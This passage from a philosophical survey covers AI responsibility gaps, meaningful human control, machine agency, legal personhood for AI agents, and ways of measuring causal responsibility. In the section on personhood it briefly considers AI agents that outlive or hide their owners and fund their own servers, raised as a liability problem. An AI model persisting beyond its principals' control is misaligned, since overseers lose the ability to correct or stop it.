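Tigard also argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technology. *Find the Gap*, a reply to several positions in the debate, agrees that people routinely hold each other responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that Tigard does not clearly explain what justifies these practices. It draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer to argue that they are justified because holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. On this view, it could make sense to call an engineer to account after an accident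 that she only partly controlled, since she and her colleagues may take more care next time. But the same reasoning might justify blaming an innocent engineer if that made people equally careful, so it also needs some limit based on fairness.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps are supposed to occur, without denying outright that they exist. He defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system did, in the sense that it would be unjust to blame anyone, and where the system's autonomy is the reason. He describes an engineer who sends out a new self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict with any precision. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer is clearly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is. So is someone who knowingly ignores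 a high risk or who wants to hurt people.

Gaps can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. But people don't usually blame a careful person who causes an accident with an ordinary machine either. Königs challenges people who believe in the gap to describe conduct that would deserve blame if it caused harm through an ordinary machine but not through an autonomous one.

Königs uses the same point against the common worry that gaps would remove people's incentive to take care. Careless people would still deserve blame, so everyone would have as much reason to be careful as before. He also rejects Sparrow's claim about justice in war. He argues that an army can avoid targeting civilians and use the least harmful means available even if nobody is responsible for a particular death, and that it can show respect for the dead in other ways, such as building monuments. In a later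 paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that what respect requires is essentially a matter of convention, at least if the weapons are only the means by which commanders kill. He still thinks a requirement based on convention is enough to support a ban.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly a point about words, since Königs could say "absence of responsibility" instead. Sparrow's bombing example is a better reply. Everyone involved may have been careful, so the case meets Königs's constraint, but the result is a massacre. With ordinary weapons, a deliberate massacre requires someone to decide on it. If a machine can carry one out without such a person, autonomy has made a difference, even though it hasn't excused any conduct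 that people used to blame.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) bases responsibility on the choice to switch the machine on. He imagines a car factory in which a person presses a start button and robots do everything else. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio argues that the robots were only executing a program that allowed them to adapt, so the redesign was not their action. He holds that a machine cannot refuse its input the way a person can choose to stay in bed when an alarm clock goes off. He also rejects Sparrow's comparison of AI systems with children who leave home, because an AI system never stops depending on people to activate it. He concludes that the commander in Sparrow's example is a proper target of blame, because the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors.

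This dependence may be weaker than he suggests. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent may keep running after its owner dies, or people may hide who controls it behind anonymous shell companies. Someone started the agent, but that person may no longer be able to stop it or answer for it.

Calderonio is right that nothing would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, but this shows only that the person who pressed it is causally responsible, as is the electrician who connected it. He seems unsure how much more responsibility to assign to the person who pressed it. When discussing the redesigned car, he says that holding this person entirely responsible for harm "may be too much", because the robots' behaviour was unforeseeable and uncontrollable, but in the conclusion he says that this person "assumes full responsibility for the system's output".

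### Running a risk and answering for the result

Choosing to run a risk doesn't make a person blameworthy for every result. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that one patient in a hundred does not survive. It is the patient's best chance, the patient understands the danger and agrees, and the surgeon operates well, but the patient dies. The surgeon chose this risk and foresaw this kind of death, so the family can reasonably ask for an explanation, but hardly anyone would blame the surgeon. The choice makes the surgeon accountable for the result, while blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking and whether the surgeon took proper care.

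Blame also depends on how specific the known risk was. A commander who has read that a weapon confuses buses with military trucks, and sends it to a road that buses use, has no better excuse than the driver who runs red lights. But suppose the weapon attacks surrendering soldiers, which it never did in testing and which nobody thought possible. She knew only in a general way that something might go wrong. People know that about any machine they use, and if that were enough for blame, they would be to blame for every accident with one. Calderonio's commander, who foresees only that the weapon "may make errors", is between these two cases.

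Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, offer a better argument for holding the commander responsible. They write that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. They find the case against developers more controversial, because developers have less power over such decisions. Unpredictability, which Matthias and Sparrow treat as an excuse, can thus be a reason to blame someone who knows about it beforehand and has the power to say no.

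But even then, someone can be held responsible only if using the machine was unreasonable. A company has the same good defence as the maker of Matthias's cancer test if it has taken every sensible precaution and its car kills far fewer people than human drivers do.

Simpson and Müller (2016), whose article Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length, accept gaps of this sort. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took all reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would likewise permit autonomous machines that reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person as small as possible, and fail as rarely as the technology allows.

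Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless failures are acceptable, but reply that the proposal assumes what is in dispute, that people can set reasonable standards of care for AI as they do for bridges. If engineers set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, while the public would have expected more. The designers of an opaque system may also not know that it puts one group at greater risk than another. These are good reasons to involve outsiders in setting the standard. But even under a fair standard, some harm will occur when everyone has met it, and I can't see whom it would be fair to blame.

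### Four gaps

The argument so far has mostly been about blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think is too narrow. They describe four responsibility gaps with different causes, some of which have little to do with machine learning.

The culpability gap, the one that concerned Matthias and Sparrow, exists when something wrongful happens but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Suppose a car with automated driving causes an avoidable crash. A driver, a car manufacturer, two software companies and several regulators all contributed, and the software changes as it receives data from other vehicles. Each may truthfully say they could not have predicted or prevented the crash.

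A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why the system reached it, and the system's designers may not know either. This gap can exist even when the diagnosis is correct and there is no harm to blame anyone for.

Public accountability is the duty of politicians and officials to explain and justify their conduct to a public body or audience that can question and judge them. When government agencies automate decisions, much of the discretion that local officials had passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate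 welfare benefits.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote socially valuable goals. A gap arises when people don't recognise this duty or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that its products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it isn't her job to limit their effects on privacy or political freedom.

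These distinctions help explain why a remedy for one problem may leave the others unsolved. A compensation fund can pay the victims of a crash, but it doesn't help the doctor explain a diagnosis. A more transparent system might help the doctor, but if people understand the system only after an accident, its transparency didn't put anyone in a better position to prevent the accident.

However, in several of these cases somebody can fairly be held responsible for the harm, so there is no responsibility gap in that sense. The manager is neglecting a duty. A contractor who refuses to explain a failure could explain it, and the agency could have required this in the contract. The difficulty is getting these people to do what they should. Calling such cases "gaps" may even help those responsible by suggesting that the technology is at fault.

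### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons, as a remedy for all four gaps. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. Both apply to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations, so a machine can meet them with the help of the people around it.

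The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system knows enough about what it can and cannot do. That person must also be aware of their moral responsibility for its behaviour and able to live up to it.

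Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after a failure in its sensing system. Prosecutors later charged the operator, who was on board to watch the car. An ordinary notion of control supports the charge, since the car would have obeyed her if she had intervened.

Applying the tracking condition means asking whose reasons the system was responding to. It served Uber's plan to develop its technology by testing unfinished features on public roads, and the Arizona authorities' aim of attracting technology companies to the state. But it failed the condition because it did not respond to the most important reason to brake, the person in the road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the authorities also seem to bear some moral culpability, and that they owe the victim's relatives and the public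 an explanation of their choices.

Tracing requires finding a person who understood the car's limits and could act on that knowledge. The operator was supposed to be this person, but whether she was depends on her training and on whether anyone could stay attentive enough for hours. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how a system can fail this condition even when the necessary motivation and abilities are all present, because different people hold them. Managers and designers may have the technical ability to prevent accidents but not the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but not the skills. To meet the condition, a company could test how long its operators stay alert and set their shifts accordingly. It could also give a safety manager full information about the car's failures and the power to take it off the road.

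The conditions help designers see what to fix before anyone is hurt, but they are less useful for deciding whom to blame afterwards. If a system failed the tracing condition, nobody had both the knowledge and the ability it demands, which seems to leave a gap. One can still blame those who put the car on the road in that state, but that relies on the earlier argument about knowingly taking risks. Tracking can also include too many people. Arizona's policy made the tests possible, but someone whose aims the tests serve may not be able to foresee and prevent a collision.

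People's reasons also conflict. A passenger wants a smooth ride with few unnecessary stops, while a pedestrian wants the car to stop whenever there is any doubt. A car cannot fully satisfy both, so someone has to decide which reason counts for more.

Calderonio objects more generally that keeping machines under control may sacrifice the benefits of automating them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can partly answer this, because their conditions for meaningful human control do not always require a supervisor. They suggest that a driverless car could meet these conditions in a dedicated lane with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic, but they doubt that a weapon could meet them on a present-day battlefield.

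A result about group decisions suggests that organisations may also have to give something up to remove every responsibility gap. Suppose three managers must decide whether a driverless car is ready, and they approve it if a majority thinks the sensors are good enough and a majority thinks the brakes are good enough.

| Manager | Sensors good enough? | Brakes good enough? | Would approve the car? |
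|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the rule, the car goes on the road, although two of the three managers would have kept it off. If it crashes, B and C can each say they thought it was unsafe. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Braham and van Hees proved that any procedure of roughly this type that has no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. A company could give one manager the final decision on every car, so that it would be clear whom to ask about a crash. But it would lose the protection of having several people check each other's judgment.

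### Taking responsibility

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create gaps, where nobody is responsible for a harm. He asks whether someone can close such a gap by volunteering to be responsible, through a speech act, which is an act performed by saying something. Consent is a speech act that works this way. When a patient agrees to an operation, it becomes permissible for the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be wrong.

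Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander can and must accept liability in advance to blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under their command may cause. Kiener rejects this and argues that people can instead make themselves morally answerable for the harm, before or after it happens.

There is a good reason to prefer the weaker commitment, which is a promise to answer people's questions. If a friend offers to go to prison in place of a murderer, the offer may be noble, but it doesn't make the friend guilty. It is similarly hard to see how a commander could come to deserve blame just by agreeing to it. But a promise to answer questions does create a duty to answer them. If the head of a hospital tells a family, "I will answer for what our system did," the family knows whom to ask and can legitimately complain if the questions go unanswered.

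A promise to accept responsibility is worth much less if the person making it doesn't know what happened. A company could appoint a junior employee to accept responsibility for everything its AI systems do, and the employee could then apologize in response to every question without explaining what happened. For Kiener's solution to work well, the person who volunteers needs access to records, experts and the people who made the important decisions.

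Relying on people to volunteer to take responsibility also doesn't help if nobody does. Goetze's work may help with this problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, describes it as a proposal for vicarious responsibility based on "moral entanglement". Parents often feel that they should apologise and make amends when their young child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they were watching the child properly. The makers of a machine may be tied to what it does in a similar way. If so, they ought to take responsibility for it and would deserve criticism if they did not.

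Kiener (2025) has since argued that the problem with AI is better described as an abundance of responsibility, in which numerous agents are responsible for the harm that AI causes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes much the same situation but concludes that there is a gap, because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. The two views are close, since if four parties each had a little control, it may be wrong to put all the blame on one of them and equally wrong to excuse them all. Under either view, though, victims may be left in much the same position if each party can blame the other three.

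### Assigning responsibility by benefit

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go mainly to people who meet two conditions. They intentionally and voluntarily exercised an earlier form of control that caused the present lack of control, and they expected to benefit personally from doing so. Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

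For Matthias's learning lift, these people are those at the company that sold it, and perhaps the building's owner. The passengers also benefit, through shorter waits, but the rule leaves them out because they had no say in installing the lift.

It is doubtful that such a person always exists. A volunteer might release free software to help blind people get around, and expect no reward. If the software later leads someone into traffic, and the volunteer was not careless, nobody may meet the second condition. Counting the volunteer's satisfaction as a personal benefit would make the condition rule out hardly anyone, because almost everyone benefits in that sense from whatever they choose to do.

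The rule also works better for deciding who should pay for damage than for deciding who is to blame. A company that expects a profit can include the cost of accidents in the product's price, which is a good reason to make it pay. But if two manufacturers took the same care with the same lift, and only one expected to make money from it, they seem equally blameworthy or equally innocent.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

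In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp propose moving the discussion from responsibility gaps to control gaps. This has a practical advantage, because people can look for missing control before any harm occurs. If a regulator finds that a car's operator has two seconds to react but needs five, it can order changes immediately, without first settling whom it would be fair to blame for a crash.

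Veluwenkamp continues this work in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), which argues that the present concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The two are easy to confuse, but the first concerns knowledge and the second concerns control. Better records would help a hospital find out, after an accident, which of five suppliers introduced an error into its software. They would not help a nurse who is in charge of a machine but has no way to stop it.

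Discussing control does not settle the question of blame. Someone has to decide how much control is enough, and a machine that meets that standard may still kill somebody, in which case the victim's relatives will ask who was responsible.

### The wish to punish

In a 2016 article, John Danaher called part of this problem the retribution gap. Königs reports that Danaher defines it as a situation in which people want retribution but nobody is a suitable target for it. Retribution means punishing people because they deserve it, whatever good or harm the punishment does. Danaher holds that negligence alone does not make someone deserve retributive blame, so the gap can exist even when an engineer was careless and should pay for the damage. He worries that people will lose trust in the legal system if it does not satisfy their desire for retribution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that he also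 thinks this unsatisfied desire may lead people to look for a scapegoat.

Königs replies that courts can still punish careless or malicious people to deter others, and that this may satisfy the public. Beyond that, he doesn't think society should cater to a desire for retribution. His view of what people ought to want is reasonable, but it doesn't address Danaher's warning about what they will do. If a jury wants to see someone punished, the operator who was sitting in the car is an obvious target, even if everyone agrees in principle that juries shouldn't think this way. Psychologists would need to study how strong the desire is when a machine causes harm.

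In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the dispute to an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people for how they treat others. Philosophers who think these feelings are central to responsibility will be more disturbed by a harm that leaves them without a proper target than philosophers who care mainly about prevention and compensation. This may be why the two sides can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap.

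### Gaps worth keeping

By 2022 Danaher had come to think that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument is about tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one important moral claim for another and no decision is free of regret. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People can pretend that such a choice isn't tragic, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone else, who then carries the burden. Danaher argues that a machine can take over the decision without suffering for it. But this reduces the burden only if people stop looking for a human to blame.

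Danaher would have people delegate a choice to a machine only if the choice is really tragic and the machine is reliable, and they should not delegate so much that they lose the ability to make moral decisions. He recognises that companies may abuse the idea. Facebook, for instance, pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when people discovered that advertisers could use them to target antisemitic ads. Danaher would require an open discussion before anyone delegates a choice, and he suggests social insurance funds to compensate people if delegation causes unexpected harm.

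The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. If hospital managers would have been responsible for dividing a budget badly themselves, it is hard to see why they should escape responsibility by having a machine divide it. Danaher answers that delegating is a separate decision, which may be blameless even if the outcome is bad. For example, two farmers who let an arbitrator divide a disputed field are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for a truly tragic choice, and when it is, little responsibility is lost by delegating the choice.

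An arbitrator can explain a decision and answer for it, but a ventilator program can't, so the comparison helps Danaher less than it seems to. People have also made much of the program's decision before a patient arrives, by choosing whether it should save the most lives, save the most years of life, or give everyone an equal chance. Danaher accepts that writing such trade-offs into a program can make them more visible and so increase the burden. He answers that designers can sometimes leave it unclear how the program weighs them. But hiding a choice from the people who made it is close to pretending that it wasn't tragic, which Danaher himself considers the least morally attractive way to cope.

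His argument is more convincing if it applies only to blame. A hospital could decide in public how its program will rank patients, and agree that no doctor or engineer will be to blame for a death that results from following the ranking. This would spare the doctors much of the guilt, and the families could still find out why the ventilator went to someone else.

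## Whether a machine can itself be responsible

If a machine could be responsible for what it does, there would be no responsibility gap even when every person involved had a good excuse. Sparrow denied that a machine could be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. But corporations cannot suffer either, and courts regularly hold them responsible. The disagreement begins with what it takes to be an agent, meaning something that acts.

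### Three criteria for an agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) try to answer this question without asking whether machines have minds. They propose three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules that govern those changes.

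A simple wall thermostat is interactive because it turns the heating on when the room gets cold, but it does nothing else. A heating controller with a fixed program and an internal clock is also autonomous, because it can switch to its night setting at ten o'clock without an outside signal. But it isn't an agent, because it follows the same rules until someone edits the program. A cleaning robot that learns over several weeks which rooms get dirty fastest, and changes its route accordingly, meets all three criteria.

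Whether a machine counts as an agent depends on what the observer can see, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. One of their examples is Menace, a device Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, holding coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that led to it, and after a win adds more of the same colours, so the device gradually stops losing. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play change and can call it an agent, but someone who looks inside the boxes sees only beads added and removed by a fixed rule, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

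The same is true of the AI agent that runs lifts. Its model's weights are fixed, but it reads a log of last week's calls. Passengers see its behaviour change, while an engineer who can read the log sees that only the model's input has changed.

This makes the criteria awkward to use for assigning responsibility. If a product counts as an agent only for people who can't see its code, a company could make its product an agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. But for deciding who should answer for an accident, the maker's level seems the right one, because it shows what the maker could have changed. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the designer's level in this way, arguing that a machine controlled by a table of rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent and that its designer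 remains responsible for it.

The criteria may also be too broad. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, points out that the tentacles of an octopus meet them, and it would be odd to hold a tentacle responsible separately from the octopus. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, prefers to define an agent more narrowly, as something that things can be "up to". This definition is closer to what people want to know after an accident, but much harder to check by watching a machine.

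### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil, and they consider it accountable for an outcome if it was the source of that outcome. Being responsible also requires the right kind of intentions, and they do not conclude that machines deserve blame. They compare machines to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a survivor in the rubble is the source of something good, although it may think it is playing a game. If a machine is the source of something bad, people can modify, disconnect or delete it.

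This meaning of accountability differs from the duty to explain and justify what happened, which a dog cannot fulfil. It is closer to causal responsibility, together with permission to correct or remove the cause. In this sense, an email filter that discards a job offer is accountable for the loss. Few people would dispute that, but the applicant may still want an explanation from whoever chose the filter.

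Someone also has to decide how good the filter must be. Floridi and Sanders judge a machine by whether it stays within a tolerance, such as a maximum percentage of misfiled messages. If the tolerance is 2% and the filter misfiles 1%, it counts as good even though it lost the job offer. The person who set the tolerance can be asked to defend that choice.

Their approach does have a practical advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it makes people less likely to "assign responsibility at any cost" when no human clearly deserves it. For example, an airline can withdraw a faulty autopilot immediately, without first finding a pilot or engineer to blame. But the inquiry into those people should still go ahead.

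### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, worries that calling computers moral agents hides the people behind them. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are moral entities, because their design makes a moral difference, but are not moral agents. She relies on a standard account of action with five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
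2. Something outwardly happens, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The mental states cause it.
4. It has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone or something that can be helped or harmed.

A computer that sends a signal to turn off a life-support machine seems to meet the last four, if its internal states can stand in for mental ones. Johnson thinks it fails the first because it has no intention that arises from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both have a gun within reach, but only John forms the intention to shoot, and Johnson thinks human freedom lies in this difference.

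She considers the objection that some computers are also unpredictable, and answers that we can't know whether their unpredictability is like human freedom. This is a good reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that they never can be.

Her argument about makers doesn't depend on this. A designer builds a machine to behave in certain ways in response to certain inputs, and a user puts it where it will receive them. Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers wanted to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She thinks the same is true of a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways of doing so. It learns the way its designer programmed it to, and if the designer and user don't know exactly what it will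 do, they are taking a risk.

Both examples involve machines that people built to do harm. The mine kills a child because its designers made it explode under anyone. A cancer detector examines an image because its makers intended it to, but when it misses a rare tumour, it does the opposite of what they intended. Johnson is right that there are always human choices to examine behind a machine, but that doesn't establish whether anyone made those choices badly.

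In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) gives another reason to excuse machines. He argues that they may choose their actions, but their designers determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices. Samuel's reply to Wiener is similar, and both arguments are weaker for a machine that learns from people other than its makers, as Matthias's lift does.

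### Nyholm's collaborators

A machine can also be an agent without acting independently. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes several grades of agency by what the agent can do. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency. A more advanced agent also follows rules while pursuing its goal, and an authority who can stop it or take over may supervise it. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and defend or change them.

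Nyholm argues that a self-driving car has every grade except the last. It finds its way to the shop, obeys traffic rules and defers to the people who supervise it. He compares it to a child raking leaves because a parent asked. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the goal and is watching, so they are doing it together. But a child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually. If an adult gets a child to carry the gun in a bank robbery, the adult is responsible for the robbery, even if the child does most of it.

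When a machine causes harm, Nyholm looks for the people who directed or supervised it. He asks who could start or stop it, whose preferences it was following, who was best placed to observe it, and who understood roughly how it worked. He also considers people's roles and whether they own the machine. Like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, he doesn't think unpredictability alone creates a responsibility gap. But he thinks there might be one if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere and joined the fighting.

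These questions are useful but can point to different people. Suppose a car follows a cyclist too closely and hits her. The passenger could have stopped the car but didn't know it was about to accelerate. The manufacturer's engineers chose the following distance and had data showing that it was too short, but they weren't there to brake. Nyholm counts the engineers' power to update the software as a form of supervision. A later update may protect other cyclists, but it gives the engineers no control over this crash. They may still be to blame for not changing the distance earlier. Nyholm accepts that it can be very difficult to decide who is most responsible when the owner chooses the destination and the company determines how the car drives.

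Whether the car is really collaborating may not matter much, because investigators would ask the same questions and find the same people responsible if it were only a complicated tool. The comparison with a child is useful mainly because it shows that doing most of the work doesn't make someone responsible.

Nyholm's line between machines and responsible agents is also less clear than it was in 2017. He wrote that a car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions, but today's chatbots can defend an answer or change it when a user objects. If this ability were enough, many of them would already be responsible agents within a conversation. However, a model's explanation may not describe what caused its answer. A model that accepts a correction may also repeat the mistake with the next user, whereas we expect an adult to remember a criticism they have accepted.

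### The comparison with corporations

Corporations are a reason to think that responsibility doesn't require a single human mind. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its environment to pursue them in light of its representations. Social scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states in these terms, and List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify, because treating it as an agent doesn't help explain its behaviour.

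List thinks many AI systems can qualify as intentional agents in the same way. His definition doesn't require learning, so it could include a chess program with fixed weights, which Floridi and Sanders would exclude. He doesn't think intentional agency is enough for responsibility, but he argues that AI systems, like corporations, might under certain conditions become responsible moral agents with limited rights.

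Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that corporations are an unsuitable model for AI agents because the two are too different. Two obvious differences are that a corporation has members and usually has assets. If a court fines a haulage company £1 million for running unsafe lorries, the company pays from its own accounts. Shareholders lose some of their profits, directors may lose their jobs, and the remaining managers have a reason to repair the lorries. The fine works because the company has assets and members who care about losing them.

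To sue an AI agent, a victim would first have to identify it. A thousand copies of a model may be running at once with the same weights but different instructions, so a court would have to decide whether the defendant is the model, one running copy, or an account under which copies act. The agent would also need money or insurance of its own to pay damages. If it owed £2 million and had only £50,000, the victim would not recover the remaining £1.95 million unless somebody else had to pay.

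Punishment is harder still, because taking money from an agent's account doesn't change its weights, so it may behave exactly as before. A penalty might deter an agent that plans ahead and needs money to reach its goals, but someone would have to build it that way or train it to respond. The roboticist Thomas Hellström argues that it will become more reasonable to assign responsibility to robots as they learn to respond to praise and blame, much as they respond to rewards in reinforcement learning. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, objects that Hellström's argument ultimately rests on people's tendency to treat robots as responsible, which doesn't show that they are. Retraining a robot may help prevent another accident without being a punishment, and it would do little about the retribution gap that worries Danaher.

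List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be a moral agent, or if someone has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take on liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent reasons to hold the group that accepts it responsible. The second objection is strong if the gap concerns blame, because signing a contract doesn't make a company guilty. It matters less to a victim who mainly needs hospital bills paid, because a contract can settle in advance who will pay them.

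### Personhood as a bundle

Lawmakers can make a machine a legal person without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that a society assigns for practical purposes. Lawmakers can grant some parts of the bundle without others, just as they can give someone the right to use land but not to sell it. They could let an AI agent make contracts and let courts sanction it, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. For other entities, the duties people owe them may matter more. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it is conscious, partly to recognise its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

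The main example of an AI agent that might need duties is one whose owner has died or is hidden behind shell companies, as described in the previous section. If the agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, it can keep running for years, and there may be nobody to sue when it causes harm. Shipping has long had this problem, because a ship can do great damage in a port while its owner is abroad. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself. If the owners don't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay it. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the agent would need a stable identity, perhaps through a public register or a cryptographic address.

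Arresting a ship helps the victim get paid, and nobody has to believe that the ship did anything wrong. The arrest doesn't establish whether the captain was drunk or the owner had skipped repairs. Making an AI agent a legal person would likewise leave open whether any human was to blame.

### Whether personhood would shield owners

Critics worry that makers and owners would use a machine's legal personhood to avoid responsibility. Suppose a delivery company registers each of its 100 robots as a separate legal person with £10,000. One of them causes an injury that costs £500,000. If the victim can sue only that robot, she gets at most £10,000 and cannot claim the £990,000 held by the others. If the company had held all the money itself and was liable for the accident, she could have recovered the full £500,000.

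Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that people may be able to build machines that are moral agents but sees no coherent reason to do so. She argues that people design both the machines and the rules about them, so they can choose not to make them moral agents.

In the maritime example, arresting a ship gives the victim something to claim against and gives an owner who wants the ship back a reason to come to court. A legislature could similarly make an AI agent liable while keeping its maker and owner liable too. The delivery company would then gain nothing by registering its robots separately. Personhood would shield the owner only if the agent's liability replaced the owner's instead of adding to it.

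But the reply is weaker for software than for ships. A ship is expensive and slow to replace. A hidden owner whose software has been arrested might start another copy elsewhere within minutes and lose only the money in the agent's account. Lawmakers could require an agent to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance before it does business, so that there is something worth seizing.

They would also have to be careful with agents that appear to have no owner. If the law excused owners who couldn't be traced, owners would have a reason to disappear. A register could require a named person or company to be responsible for each agent, and a successor to take over if that person dies. This wouldn't cover an agent whose owner never registered it, so courts would still need the power to seize any money the agent had.

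## Measuring how much of an outcome is due to the human

Arguments about responsibility gaps often depend on how much a person contributed to what a machine did. Computer scientists and engineers have tried to measure this contribution, meaning causal responsibility rather than blame. One measure counts how many other things would have had to change for a person's act to decide the outcome. Another estimates how much of a system's behaviour remains uncertain to someone who knows everything the machine did. The same operator can score 1 on one measure and 0 on the other.

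### Counting the changes

A simple way to test whether a person caused an outcome is to check whether it would still have happened if that person had acted differently. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. Suppose eleven managers vote on whether to release a driverless car, six votes are enough, and all eleven vote yes. No single manager could have stopped the release by voting no, so by this test none of them caused it.

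Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), solve this by also imagining changes to what other people did. They look for N, the smallest number of changes needed before one person's act would decide the outcome, and give that act a degree of responsibility of

1 / (N + 1)

In the managers' vote, five others would have to switch to no before any one of the remaining yes votes became decisive, so N is 5 and each manager scores 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, N would be 0 and each of the six who voted yes would score 1. In a vote of 1001–0, each voter scores 1/501. An act that was not a cause scores 0.

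These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. The eleven managers' scores add up to almost 2, and those in the 6–5 vote add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, so a court could not use it directly to divide damages.

Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a component scores 1, its failure alone can change the outcome, so engineers want every score to be low. Redundancy lowers these scores, but it also lowers the scores of people. A company could reduce each manager's score from 1/6 to 1/501 by inviting 990 more people to vote, without making any manager more careful.

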